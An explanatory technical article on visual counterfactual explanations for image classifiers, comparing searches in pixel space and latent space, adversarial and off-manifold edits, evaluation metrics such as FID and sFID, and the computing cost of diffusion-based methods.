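# Counterfactual images made in latent space or pixel space: computing cost, faithfulness to the classifier and off-manifold edits

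## What a counterfactual image is and the two spaces it can be made in

A counterfactual image is a copy of a picture, edited as little as possible to make an image classifier give it a different label from the original. Researchers in explainable AI make these images to find out what a trained classifier responds to. That classifier is called the *target classifier*, and its weights stay fixed while the picture is edited.

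Smiles are the usual test case for counterfactual methods. CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 face photographs, lists 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face, and a neural network trained on it can sort faces into "smiling" and "not smiling". If the network labels a face "not smiling", a counterfactual method edits the photograph until the label flips. In a good result, the mouth is wider and its corners are higher, while the hair, the background and the person's identity look the same. When Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) made this edit in *MaskDiME*, the changes were mostly around the mouth and the other parts of the face involved in expression.

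A heat map (or saliency map) of the same decision colours each pixel by its influence on the classifier's output. Here it would probably highlight the mouth, showing the reader where the evidence lies. The edited face also shows what kind of change there would have altered the label. This matters more when the evidence is something absent from the picture. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the example of a classifier whose label changes from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair darkens, and also when the person gains a beard. A heat map might colour the chin of a clean-shaven face, but it would not show that adding a beard changes the label. A developer needs to know about the beard in particular, since it has no bearing on hair colour.

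If a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because one counterfactual shows only some of the things a decision depends on. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes this point and sets out the objective that most later work adapts.

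### The counterfactual objective

Wachter and colleagues had decisions about people in mind, such as loans. An applicant who earns £30,000 learns that the bank would have lent to someone earning £45,000. To find the altered input $x'$, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f(x')$ is the classifier's output for the altered input $x'$, and $y'$ is the output the user asks about. The squared term is a classification loss, which grows as the output gets further from $y'$ and is zero when the two are equal. The distance $d(x,x')$ penalises any change to the original. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance. The search finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. Running the search from several random starting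 points gives several solutions, and those other than the best can serve as alternative explanations.

Image papers change some of the details. They usually replace the squared loss with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label, and they often put a weight on each term. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write

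$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),y'\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x),$$

where only the ratio of the two weights affects where the minimum lies. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up the absolute changes in all variables (the $L_1$ distance), after dividing each change by that variable's typical spread in the data. A variable that differs a lot between people may then move further at the same price, and the $L_1$ form tends to leave most variables untouched. Image papers mostly use plain $L_1$ or $L_2$ distances between pixel values. Many add a perceptual distance, which compares the features that a separate network extracts from the two pictures.

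### Why a search over pixels gives adversarial edits

The obvious way to apply this objective to a photograph is to treat every colour value of every pixel as a variable and follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. *Pixel space* is the set of all possible combinations of those values. For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, it has 49,152 coordinates.

A search in pixel space usually ends in an *adversarial edit*, a change that flips the label without changing what a person would say the image shows. A linear classifier shows why. Let its score be $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixel values, and suppose the label flips to "smiling" once the score has risen by $\Delta$. The shortest change that flips the label (in $L_2$ distance) runs along $w$ and has length $\Delta/\lVert w\rVert$. Drawing a smile moves the image in a different direction, at an angle $\theta$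 to $w$, and takes a change of length $\Delta/(\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta)$. Unless the weights look like a smile, $\cos\theta$ is small and this change is much longer, so an optimiser that minimises distance will not draw a smile.

Tiny changes to individual pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's score because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if each of $n$ coordinates moves by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. In the 128-by-128 image, an invisible shift of one brightness level out of 255 at every coordinate raises the score as much as taking 193 coordinates of average weight from black to full brightness.

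Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the error to 99%. The shift is visible, but people can still read the digits, and the pattern it adds does not look related to 3s or 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and they showed it working on a large image network with a change too small to see.

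Later attempts to apply the counterfactual objective directly to images did about as poorly as this predicts. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) tried it on handwritten digits, and it failed to produce digits of the target class even though they had trained the classifiers to resist adversarial changes.

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They blamed its failure to explain on the distance functions in common use, which favour small changes to many pixels, and also suspected that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, rejected both accounts. They replied that sparse changes do not help much, because other researchers had fooled networks by altering a single pixel. They also held that adversarial images are not impossible objects,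 since some still fool networks after being printed and photographed. They argued instead that income means something to a loan applicant while the value of one pixel means nothing to anybody, so the same computation can explain a loan decision but gives a baffling result for an image.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguished the two by their relation to the true label and by how strictly the edit must stay close to the original. The true label is the more useful test for images, because editing a face to smile changes its true label to "smiling", whereas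 adding invisible noise leaves the true label unchanged.

In response to both diagnoses, most methods now keep the search near realistic images, and some also use coarser coordinates instead of pixels.

### The data manifold and the models that stand in for it

Setting all 49,152 coordinates at random gives static and practically never a face. Realistic images fill only a thin, curved region of pixel space, called the *data manifold*. An *off-manifold edit* takes an image out of that region, whether or not a person can see the difference. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) points out that such an edit makes the explanation ambiguous, because a viewer cannot tell whether the label flipped because of what the edit inserted or because the image no longer resembled the data. To prevent this, *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026)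 adds a condition to the objective that the edited image must have at least a minimum probability density among real images of the target class. The condition is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for the manifold, so a generative model trained on real images has to stand in for it. Staying on the manifold also doesn't fully solve the problem, since Bender and colleagues note that classifiers have spurious local quirks along it too.

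A *latent space* is a space of codes for images. An encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a code $z=E(x)$, and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image, with $D(E(x))\approx x$. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues made such spaces standard in image generation with *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). They argued that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail people cannot perceive, so an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) can remove that detail before the generator models the content. Their encoder shrinks each side of the image by a fixed factor, so a factor of 8 turns a 256-by-256 image into a 32-by-32 grid of codes.

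The counterfactual objective is the same in latent space, except that the search is over $z'$ and the classifier receives the decoded image $D(z')$. Compression alone is not enough to produce meaningful changes. Farid and colleagues tried gradient search directly on an autoencoder's codes and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. A diffusion model running on the same kind of codes gave more meaningful ones.

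A *diffusion model* generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this could produce high-quality pictures. A clean image $x$ becomes a noisy one at step $t$ by the noising formula

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Training teaches a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise in $x_t$. To generate, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what the network predicts; Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps.

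The same network offers a shortcut. Put its prediction in place of $\epsilon$, solve the noising formula for $x$, and the result is a *clean-image estimate*, a guess at the finished picture made in one step from a noisy state:

$$\hat{x}_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The guess is rough when $x_t$ is mostly noise and improves as the noise goes.

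*Flow matching* trains a generator to predict a velocity instead of noise. In the common straight-line version, the path from noise to data is $x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon$, so $t=0$ is pure noise and $t=1$ is the clean image, the reverse of the order in diffusion. The velocity along that path is $x-\epsilon$, and a network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it from $x_t$ and $t$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. The clean-image estimate is again a single formula, $\hat{x}_t=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$, which covers the rest of the path in one step. *AnyPhoto* (2026), a paper on generating pictures of several people, notes that the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are based on flow matching.

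### The guided-editing loop

Most current methods combine these parts in a similar way, following a pattern that goes back to DiME. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME as the first counterfactual method built on a diffusion model. In pixel space, the pattern works as follows.

1. Add noise to the original image, but only up to an intermediate level. Pure noise would erase the person in the picture, and too little noise leaves no room for a smile. DiME starts at step 60 of 200.
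2. From the current noisy state, make a clean image.
3. Give that clean image to the target classifier. Compute the classification loss for the target label, add the distance to the original, and take the gradient of the sum.
4. Carry the gradient back to the noisy state and take the next denoising step, shifted in the direction that lowers the loss. This shift is called *guidance*.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left. If the label has not flipped, raise the weight on the classification loss and start again, much as Wachter and colleagues raised $\lambda$.

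The generator pulls each step towards a realistic image and the classifier pulls it towards the target label.

Step 2 is needed because the classifier being explained has, in general, only received clean images. Earlier work on guided diffusion skipped this step by training a special classifier on noisy images, but retraining the classifier here would mean explaining a different model. Methods differ in how they get the clean image. DiME runs the whole remaining denoising process at every step. Guo and colleagues use the one-step estimate instead, following an earlier method called FastDiME. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, argue that errors in that estimate can make the classifier's gradient unstable, so they use a different generator that predicts a clean image in a single pass.

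Step 4 also uses a shortcut. Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through every denoising step that produced the clean image, which takes too much memory. DiME instead solves the noising formula for the clean image, treats that image as a rescaled copy of the noisy state, and divides the gradient by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.

Some methods do not fit this pattern. ACE, the 2023 method of Jeanneret and colleagues, runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the image, but briefly noises and denoises the image before the classifier receives it, so that the attack cannot succeed by adding fine-grained noise. FiRe refines the image at a single noise level. CounterFlow, by Sevellec and colleagues, uses the classifier during training instead. It trains a flow to carry images directly from one class to another, and then needs no gradient from the classifier when it is used.

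The loop is the same for latent codes. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is a convenient example because it uses flow matching. It encodes the photograph, mixes the code with noise (60% code, 40% noise), and follows the predicted velocity to the noise-free end in 20 equal steps. At each step it extrapolates to a clean code and decodes that code into an image for the classifier. It then backpropagates the classifier's gradient through the decoder to the code and uses it to adjust the velocity. Decoding the final code gives the edited image.

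A latent loop generates on a much smaller grid, but it needs the decoder at every step because the target classifier accepts only images. The decoder changes the classifier's gradient before it reaches the code. Encoding and decoding also alter the picture slightly in places where no edit was requested. To deal with this, Zeng and colleagues, in *CLEAR*, paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the *editable region*, the part of the picture where a mask allows changes.

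### Flip rate, FID and sFID

The *flip rate*, one of three numbers that appear in almost every comparison of these methods, is the share of counterfactual images to which the target classifier gives the intended label. It depends heavily on settings. With its default settings, DiME flipped only 41% of faces in CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA, but this rose to 97% when Jeanneret and colleagues strengthened the guidance. By 2026, CLEAR reached 99.6% on the CelebA-HQ smile task.

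*FID*, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. It comes from Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. A standard image network turns every picture into a list of features, and each set of pictures then has a mean feature vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

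$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Lower is better, and two identical sets score zero.

That last property is a problem for counterfactuals, because each is mostly a copy of a real image in the comparison set. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect FID but a very low flip rate. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore introduced *sFID*, or split FID. They divide the data randomly into two halves, edit the images in one half, compare them with the other, and average the results over ten splits. On CelebA smiles, the better variant of ACE had an FID of 1.27 against DiME's 3.17, but an sFID of 3.97 against 4.89. ACE copies the original pixels back outside a mask, so much of its lead on FID probably came from parts of the picture it had not edited. Even sFID has weaknesses as a test for off-manifold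 edits.

Both distances measure *realism*, how much an edited image looks like real data. Many papers call this "fidelity". Jeanneret and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, use the word for what FID measures, and CLEAR uses it for the quality of the counterfactual images. Bender and colleagues instead use it for whether an explanation correctly describes what the classifier does, which is called *faithfulness* here. A counterfactual can be realistic without being faithful. If a classifier relies on the background of a photograph, for example, a counterfactual with a well-rendered smile is realistic but misleading. Bender and colleagues would rather have an ugly counterfactual that exposes the classifier's reliance on the background.

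## Choosing the space: what a decoder does to the classifier's gradient

Changing an image's pixels and changing its latent code can produce very different pictures, even with the same classifier, loss and starting photograph. A latent search backpropagates the classifier's gradient through the decoder to update the code, and the decoder then turns the change in the code into a change in the image. Together, these two steps shrink some directions of change in the image far more than others.

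### One step on the code, seen in the image

Let $x=D(z)$ be the decoded image and $f(x)$ the target classifier's score for the target label. In pixel space, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the image by

$$\Delta x=\eta\,\nabla_x f.$$

A latent search changes $z$ instead. The decoder's Jacobian $J$ links the two. It is a matrix of slopes, with one row for each pixel value and one column for each number in the code, and each entry gives the rate at which that pixel value changes with that code number. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the code is $J^\top\nabla_x f$, so the code moves by $\Delta z=\eta J^\top\nabla_x f$. For a small step, the decoded image moves by $J\,\Delta z$, which gives

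$$\Delta x\approx\eta\,JJ^\top\,\nabla_x f.$$

The latent step is therefore the pixel step multiplied by $JJ^\top$. The singular value decomposition of $J$ gives perpendicular directions $u_i$ in pixel space, each with a size $\sigma_i$, which is the distance the image moves along $u_i$ when the code moves one unit in the matching direction. $JJ^\top$ multiplies the gradient's component along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. One factor of $\sigma_i$ comes from using $J^\top$ to turn the pixel gradient into a gradient on the code, and the other from using $J$ to turn the code's step back into a change in the image, so a direction the decoder barely produces is weakened twice. If the decoder cannot produce a direction at all, $\sigma_i$ is zero and that component of the gradient disappears, however large it was.

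Suppose an image has only two coordinates, the first running along the data manifold and the second leading off it. Let the decoder's Jacobian be $J=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.1)$, so that the decoder produces off-manifold changes only weakly, and let the pixel gradient be $(1,10)$. A pixel step moves the image by $(1,10)$, so the off-manifold change is ten times the on-manifold change. A latent step multiplies the pixel gradient by $JJ^\top=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ and moves the image by $(1,\,0.1)$, so the off-manifold change is a tenth of the on-manifold change.

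The off-manifold part of the step is a hundred times smaller in latent space than in pixel space, but it still accounts for half of the rise in the score. To first order, each coordinate raises the score by its gradient times its step. In pixel space, the on-manifold coordinate contributes 1 and the off-manifold coordinate contributes 100. In latent space, each contributes 1, even though the off-manifold change is too small to notice beside the on-manifold one. With a gradient of $(1,100)$, the latent step would be $(1,1)$, and the off-manifold coordinate would supply 99% of the rise. A decoder protects the search only if it suppresses the off-manifold directions enough to outweigh the classifier's steepness along them.

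### Diffeomorphic counterfactuals

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, derived this relation and proved conditions under which the off-manifold factors vanish. They mainly use normalizing flows, networks that turn Gaussian noise into images through exactly invertible layers. Running a flow backwards gives the code of any image, so it needs no separate encoder. "Diffeomorphic" describes such a map, which is smooth and has a smooth inverse.

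The proofs assume that real images fill a thin slab of thickness $\delta$ around a surface of much lower dimension than pixel space. The first theorem, which covers flows, shows that $\sigma^2$ goes to zero in every direction across the slab as $\delta$ goes to zero, provided the flow's distribution of images is close enough to the real one (a Kullback–Leibler divergence below some $\varepsilon<1$). This happens because Gaussian codes have a spread of about one unit in every direction, and a good flow must map nearly all of them into the slab. One unit of code across the slab can then move the image by only about $\delta$, so a slab of thickness 0.01 gives a suppression factor of roughly 0.0001.

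The second theorem extends the result to autoencoders and GANs (generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones). It also assumes that the decoder can produce every image on the manifold.

Both results hold in the limit of small steps and a well-trained generator. The manifold of real images has some thickness, and neither theorem bounds how steeply the classifier's output can change across it. Dombrowski and colleagues remark that a classifier learns only from images on the manifold, which leaves its gradient in other directions more or less arbitrary. They checked part of the assumption on real images. Averaged over 100 images per dataset, $JJ^\top$ had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, as expected if the manifold is thin.

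The first test of the method used points on a helix in three dimensions, a toy problem where the manifold has a known formula. The upper and lower halves of the helix were the two classes. Over 1,000 successful searches in each space, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for searches on the raw coordinates and 0.01 for searches on the flow's codes.

In the image experiments, they turned handwritten fours into nines, non-blond CelebA faces into blond ones, and healthy chest X-rays into X-rays with an enlarged heart, stopping each search at 99% confidence. The pixel searches added unstructured noise. In the latent searches, the gap at the top of the four closed into a loop while the slant and thickness of the stroke stayed the same, and the changes to the faces were mostly in the hair. Separately trained support vector machines, which are a simple classifier of another type, also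 gave the target label to the latent edits much more often than to the pixel edits.

On CelebA, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the pixel search moved a face by 2.8 units on average, measured between pixel values, while the latent search moved it by 19. Measured between the flow's codes, the pixel search moved the face farther, by 474 compared with 138 for the latent search. The pixel search's edit was invisible, but it changed the code nearly as much as swapping the photograph for one of a different non-blond person, which changed it by 542 on average. A small $\sigma$ has this effect because a large change in the code then produces only a slight change in the image.

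That comparison is not independent evidence, because the flow that measured the distances also made the latent edits. The support vector machines are a better check but still a fairly weak one, since the CelebA machine classified only 85% of test images correctly. The searches used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient, so their steps were not exactly the $JJ^\top$ steps of the derivation.

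### Variational autoencoders and the REVISE plateau

Searching over codes predates this analysis. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced REVISE, which mostly uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is an autoencoder whose training also pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution, so that codes near the centre tend to decode to something plausible. REVISE encodes the input, then takes gradient steps on the code to lower the usual sum of classification loss and distance, and stops when the label flips.

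For one client likely to default, REVISE suggested a credit record in which the largest bill of the past six months was about 1,549 and the most recent bill about 2,060. Joshi and colleagues pointed out that no real client could have both. So a decoder can produce an off-manifold record even when the data have only eight or so familiar variables.

Theobald and colleagues later ran REVISE on handwritten digits. Its images were cleaner than those of a pixel search, but some were still ambiguous, and one didn't look like a digit even though the classifier gave it at least a 99% probability of being a 1. Averaging the loss over 50 classifiers, in the hope that they would not all have the same errors, made little difference.

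To find out why, they took the codes of two digits from different classes, moved in a straight line from one to the other, and plotted the classifier's probability for the target class along the way. The probability stayed near 0, jumped, and then stayed near 1. They call this the plateau effect. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a plateau near the decision boundary, though these curves are steep at the boundary and flat on either side.

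Theobald and colleagues trace the shape to the empty space between classes. In pixel space, the images of each digit form a cluster, with unrealistic images in between. A classifier trained on pixels can put its boundary anywhere in that gap, and the cross-entropy loss encourages a steep one. The VAE gives most of its latent space to the clusters and compresses the gap into a thin layer. A search that starts among the 5s gets almost no gradient at first, then a sudden jump as it enters the layer. The target probability soon reaches 99% and the search stops, often before the image has reached the cluster of 1s. The curves also had several bumps, and in one attempt to turn a 3 into an 8, the search spent over 200 steps at a local peak and ended with an unrealistic image.

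The decoder is continuous, so it has to produce images for the codes between a 5 and a 1, whether or not any real image looks like them. Where this layer of codes is thin in code space but wide in pixel space, a small change in the code produces a large change in the image, so $\sigma$ is large and the decoder amplifies the step. This failure is different from the one that $JJ^\top$ prevents.

Theobald and colleagues' remedy, Clarity, trains an ensemble of classifiers directly on the codes. The probability then rises smoothly between classes, and the gradient no longer passes through the decoder. But Clarity explains its own classifiers, so it cannot show what an existing target classifier responds to.

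Dombrowski and colleagues compared REVISE on CelebA with the diffeomorphic method, which is REVISE without the distance term, using the same flow for both. With the distance term, the faces stayed closer to the originals, but the support vector machines classified them as the target class less often. This is probably because a pixel distance favours small changes to pixels, which brings back some of the tendency towards adversarial edits that the latent space was meant to remove.

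### GANs and features the generator does not draw

VAEs tend to give blurry pictures, while GANs give sharp ones. Dombrowski and colleagues used a pretrained GAN to make edits at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. But a standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for a given photograph takes a separate search or a separately trained network, and there may be no code that reproduces the photograph exactly. In their tests on smaller CelebA images, the GAN failed to reproduce one person's arm, and busy backgrounds changed even more once the edit began.

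A generator may also be unable to draw the features the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (2021) raises this problem for photographs of the retina. A GAN can learn to produce convincing retinas without the small signs of a particular disease, because nothing in its training marks them as important. No code then produces an image with those signs, so no search over codes can explain a classifier that detects the disease. In the terms used above, $\sigma$ is zero for those signs, and $JJ^\top$ removes them from the gradient just as it removes adversarial noise.

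StylEx, the method that paper introduced, avoids this problem by using the classifier to train the generator. It trains an encoder and a StyleGAN2 generator together while keeping the classifier fixed. The generator receives the classifier's output as an extra input, and an added loss grows when the classifier responds differently to an image and to its reconstruction. The loss therefore rises if the generator leaves out a sign of disease that the classifier relies on.

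StylEx makes its edits by searching the generator's style coordinates, each of which tends to control one visible attribute, rather than by following a gradient. It changes each coordinate in turn, measures the average effect on the classifier's score over many images, and keeps the coordinate with the largest effect. It then sets aside the images that this coordinate is enough to explain and repeats the process on the rest. For a classifier of cats and dogs, StylEx found attributes such as the shape of the eyes, an open or closed mouth, and pointed or dropped ears. A list of separate attributes is easier to read than a single edit that changes everything at once. However, each classifier needs its own generator, and a generator trained using the classifier's scores may exaggerate the features the classifier responds to.

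### Invertible flows and diffusion autoencoders

A flow cannot lose a feature the way a GAN can, because every image has exactly one code, which decodes back to exactly that image. But this also means that no $\sigma$ is ever zero, which weakens the protection against off-manifold edits. That protection now depends on $\sigma$ being small in the off-manifold directions. Flows are also awkward to scale, since every layer has to be as wide as the image.

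Lenkiewicz and colleagues give another reason not to use flows on raw pixels: the flows may learn how neighbouring pixels go together but miss what the picture shows. Their method, PLACE, therefore searches the codes of an ordinary autoencoder and uses a flow only to estimate how probable each code is for the target class. A code with low probability adds to the loss.

On handwritten digits, PLACE's codes had clearly higher log density (−121) than those of REVISE (−136) or Clarity (−134). On CelebA smiles, REVISE's codes had the highest log density (−1,909 against −1,951 for PLACE), but its images were by far the worst, with an FID of 443 against 124. Log density is therefore a weak safeguard against poor images of faces. The flip rate was no help in detecting the problem either, because all three methods flipped every image.

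Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, use a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image as a short semantic code, typically 512 numbers, and a noise code as large as the image. A diffusion model generates the picture from both codes and reconstructs photographs accurately. Changing the semantic code can add or remove a moustache, while changing only the noise code affects details such as earrings or the arrangement of individual hairs.

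This division suits a counterfactual search, which can change the 512 numbers of the semantic code and hold the noise code fixed, so that the classifier's gradient can't alter the fine detail. A small change to the semantic code can move the image in at most 512 independent directions, out of 49,152 for a 128-by-128 picture, and most of them correspond to something visible. After examining one image, Sobieski and Biecek found single directions that flipped the classifier's decision across a whole dataset. The drawback is that a classifier that depends on fine texture will appear to depend on something else, because the texture is in the noise code, which the search doesn't change.

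The gradient is also hard to compute, because it has to pass back through the classifier and then through a long chain of denoising steps. Sobieski and Biecek avoid this by training a small network to imitate how the classifier responds to changes in the code, and using that network's gradient instead. They do this partly because they want to explain classifiers whose internals they cannot access.

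### Why a latent diffusion autoencoder does not protect the search by itself

The autoencoders in latent diffusion models compress much less. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder encodes a 256-by-256-pixel image as a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 4,096 numbers. Farid and colleagues got only imperceptible, adversarial changes from a gradient search directly on such codes, and more meaningful ones once they added a diffusion model (Section 1). They mention the first result briefly and do not analyse it. The geometry suggests an explanation, even though the $JJ^\top$ argument might seem to rule that result out.

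The theorem for flows works because a good flow turns nearly all of its codes into realistic images. A latent diffusion autoencoder, by contrast, is trained to reproduce real pictures of every sort, with little constraint on what other codes decode to. It can reproduce faces, fur, printed text and gravel, and its codes describe a picture roughly patch by patch, so a code can put a trace of gravel on a cheek. For a set of face photographs, that change is off-manifold, but the decoder can produce it about as easily as a smile. The change's $\sigma$ is therefore not small, so $JJ^\top$ hardly suppresses it.

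Many tiny changes across 4,096 latent numbers can still add up to a flipped label, as they can across pixels. The autoencoder removes the finest noise, but a classifier has many other weaknesses.

A diffusion model trained on these codes learns which combinations occur in real images, which the autoencoder does not, and its denoising steps tend to remove the others. In a latent diffusion method, most of the protection against off-manifold edits therefore comes from the diffusion model, and the autoencoder mainly provides a smaller grid to work on. Even with the diffusion model, Farid and colleagues added a filter for the classifier's gradient.

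A diffusion model in pixel space can offer similar protection without passing the image through a compressed code. Bender and colleagues treat the whole denoising chain as a decoder and pass the classifier's gradient back through it, which suppresses the part of the gradient that points off the manifold.

### Adversarial edits on the manifold

Even if a decoder produced every realistic image and nothing else, a search over its codes could end in an adversarial edit. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) showed this with experiments on letters, digits, clothes and faces.

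They began by measuring how far ordinary pixel-space adversarial examples were from the manifold. This was easy for one of their datasets because its exact decoder is available. The dataset consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each shifted, stretched, sheared and rotated by known amounts. The nearest point on the manifold to an adversarial letter was almost always the original letter, so the edits were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, and $JJ^\top$ suppresses edits in that direction.

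Then they searched on the manifold. They encoded each image, used the gradient to find a small change to the code that made the classifier wrong, and decoded the result. This is the same calculation as a latent counterfactual search, except that for the real datasets they trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so that an edited 8 would still be an 8. They needed this because they define an on-manifold adversarial example as one where the classifier's label changes but the most probable true label stays the same.

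Such examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, but they turned up in every dataset. Removing the tail of a handwritten 8 was enough to get it misclassified, as was removing the collar of a pullover. For the real datasets, part of the effect could come from imperfect decoders, and Stutz and colleagues say the quality of their face generator limited the results on CelebA. The letters are better evidence because their decoder is exact, and the search still found misclassified letters that differed from the originals only in shift, stretch, shear and rotation.

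No choice of latent space removes these edits, because they lie along directions that a good decoder must be able to produce, where $\sigma$ is large. Bender and colleagues make the same point about current methods. They list the diffeomorphic method, DiME and ACE among those with no mechanism against spurious changes of the classifier's output along the manifold.

It is less clear that removing all of them would be good. The beard from section 1 fits Stutz and colleagues' definition exactly, since a blond person who grows a beard is still blond, yet it was the edit a developer most needed to see. Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors, and found that training on them improves accuracy. An explanation that exposes such an error is useful, provided the error is typical of the classifier. Bender and colleagues worry that the search may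 instead find a local quirk that is not representative of how the classifier behaves on most images. A single edited picture is not enough to distinguish the two cases, but one way to do so is to make the same change to many other photographs and see whether their labels flip too.

### What speaks for each space

A search in pixel space can make a wider range of edits than one in latent space. Anything a classifier responds to is a pattern of pixel values, so a pixel search can in principle show it, even if it is a lesion a few pixels wide. The search also starts from the original photograph rather than a decoder's slightly altered copy. On its own, though, it mostly finds adversarial noise, so in practice it also needs a generative model, which rules out some of those edits. For example, a diffusion model trained on few images of lesions will tend to remove them as it denoises.

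Latent space is better suited to classifiers that depend on large, visible attributes such as a smile or hair colour. A shorter latent code allows fewer ways to flip the label with scattered small changes and makes an edit more likely to correspond to something people can name, but it also leaves out more of the image.

The omissions are dangerous because they are hard to notice. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays has learned to recognise the faint grain of one hospital's scanner, because that hospital treats most of the patients with enlarged hearts, and also gives a little weight to heart size. A decoder that cannot reproduce the grain removes it from the gradient, so the search can raise the score only by enlarging the heart until the label flips. The edited X-ray looks realistic and the label really does flip, so a doctor who sees it will conclude that the classifier judges by heart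 size. A pixel-space method with a generator that can draw the grain might show the real cause, although the doctor might well mistake it for adversarial noise.

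## Estimating the computing cost

The usual argument for latent space is speed. Rombach and colleagues proposed latent diffusion in 2021 because running a diffusion model on full-size images took so much computing. Working in latent space greatly reduces the computing needed for the generator alone. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) lists how much computing various generators need for one pass on a 256-by-256 image. ADM-G, a pixel-space diffusion model from 2021, needs 1,120 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations), while DiT-XL/2, a latent diffusion model from 2023, needs 119, about a ninth as much.

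A counterfactual search gets only part of that saving because it runs the decoder at every step instead of once at the end, and the standard decoder takes more compute than the generator.

### A formula for one explanation

The cost of one counterfactual image is roughly

$$C\approx R\,T\,\big(a_{\text{gen}}\,c_{\text{gen}}+a_{\text{dec}}\,c_{\text{dec}}+a_{\text{cls}}\,c_{\text{cls}}\big).$$

Here $T$ is the number of guided steps in one attempt and $R$ is the number of attempts. The three $c$ terms are the amounts of compute needed for one forward pass through each of the generator, the decoder and the target classifier. A pixel-space method has no decoder, so its decoder term is zero.

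Each $a$ is the number of passes through that network per step, with a forward pass counted as one. Backpropagating through a network with fixed weights takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so a network that needs both counts as two.

These counts differ a lot between methods. MaskDiME has $a_{\text{gen}}=1$ because it uses DiME's shortcut and never sends the gradient back through the generator. LDCE, the latent method of Farid and colleagues, runs its generator forward twice per step, once with the target class as a prompt and once without. FiRe sends the gradient back through its generator, so $a_{\text{gen}}=2$. To decide where to edit, it also averages the classifier's gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image, which adds 40 to $a_{\text{cls}}$. The copies run in parallel, so they take less time than the count suggests. The formula leaves out the separate network that many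 methods run to compute the perceptual distance.

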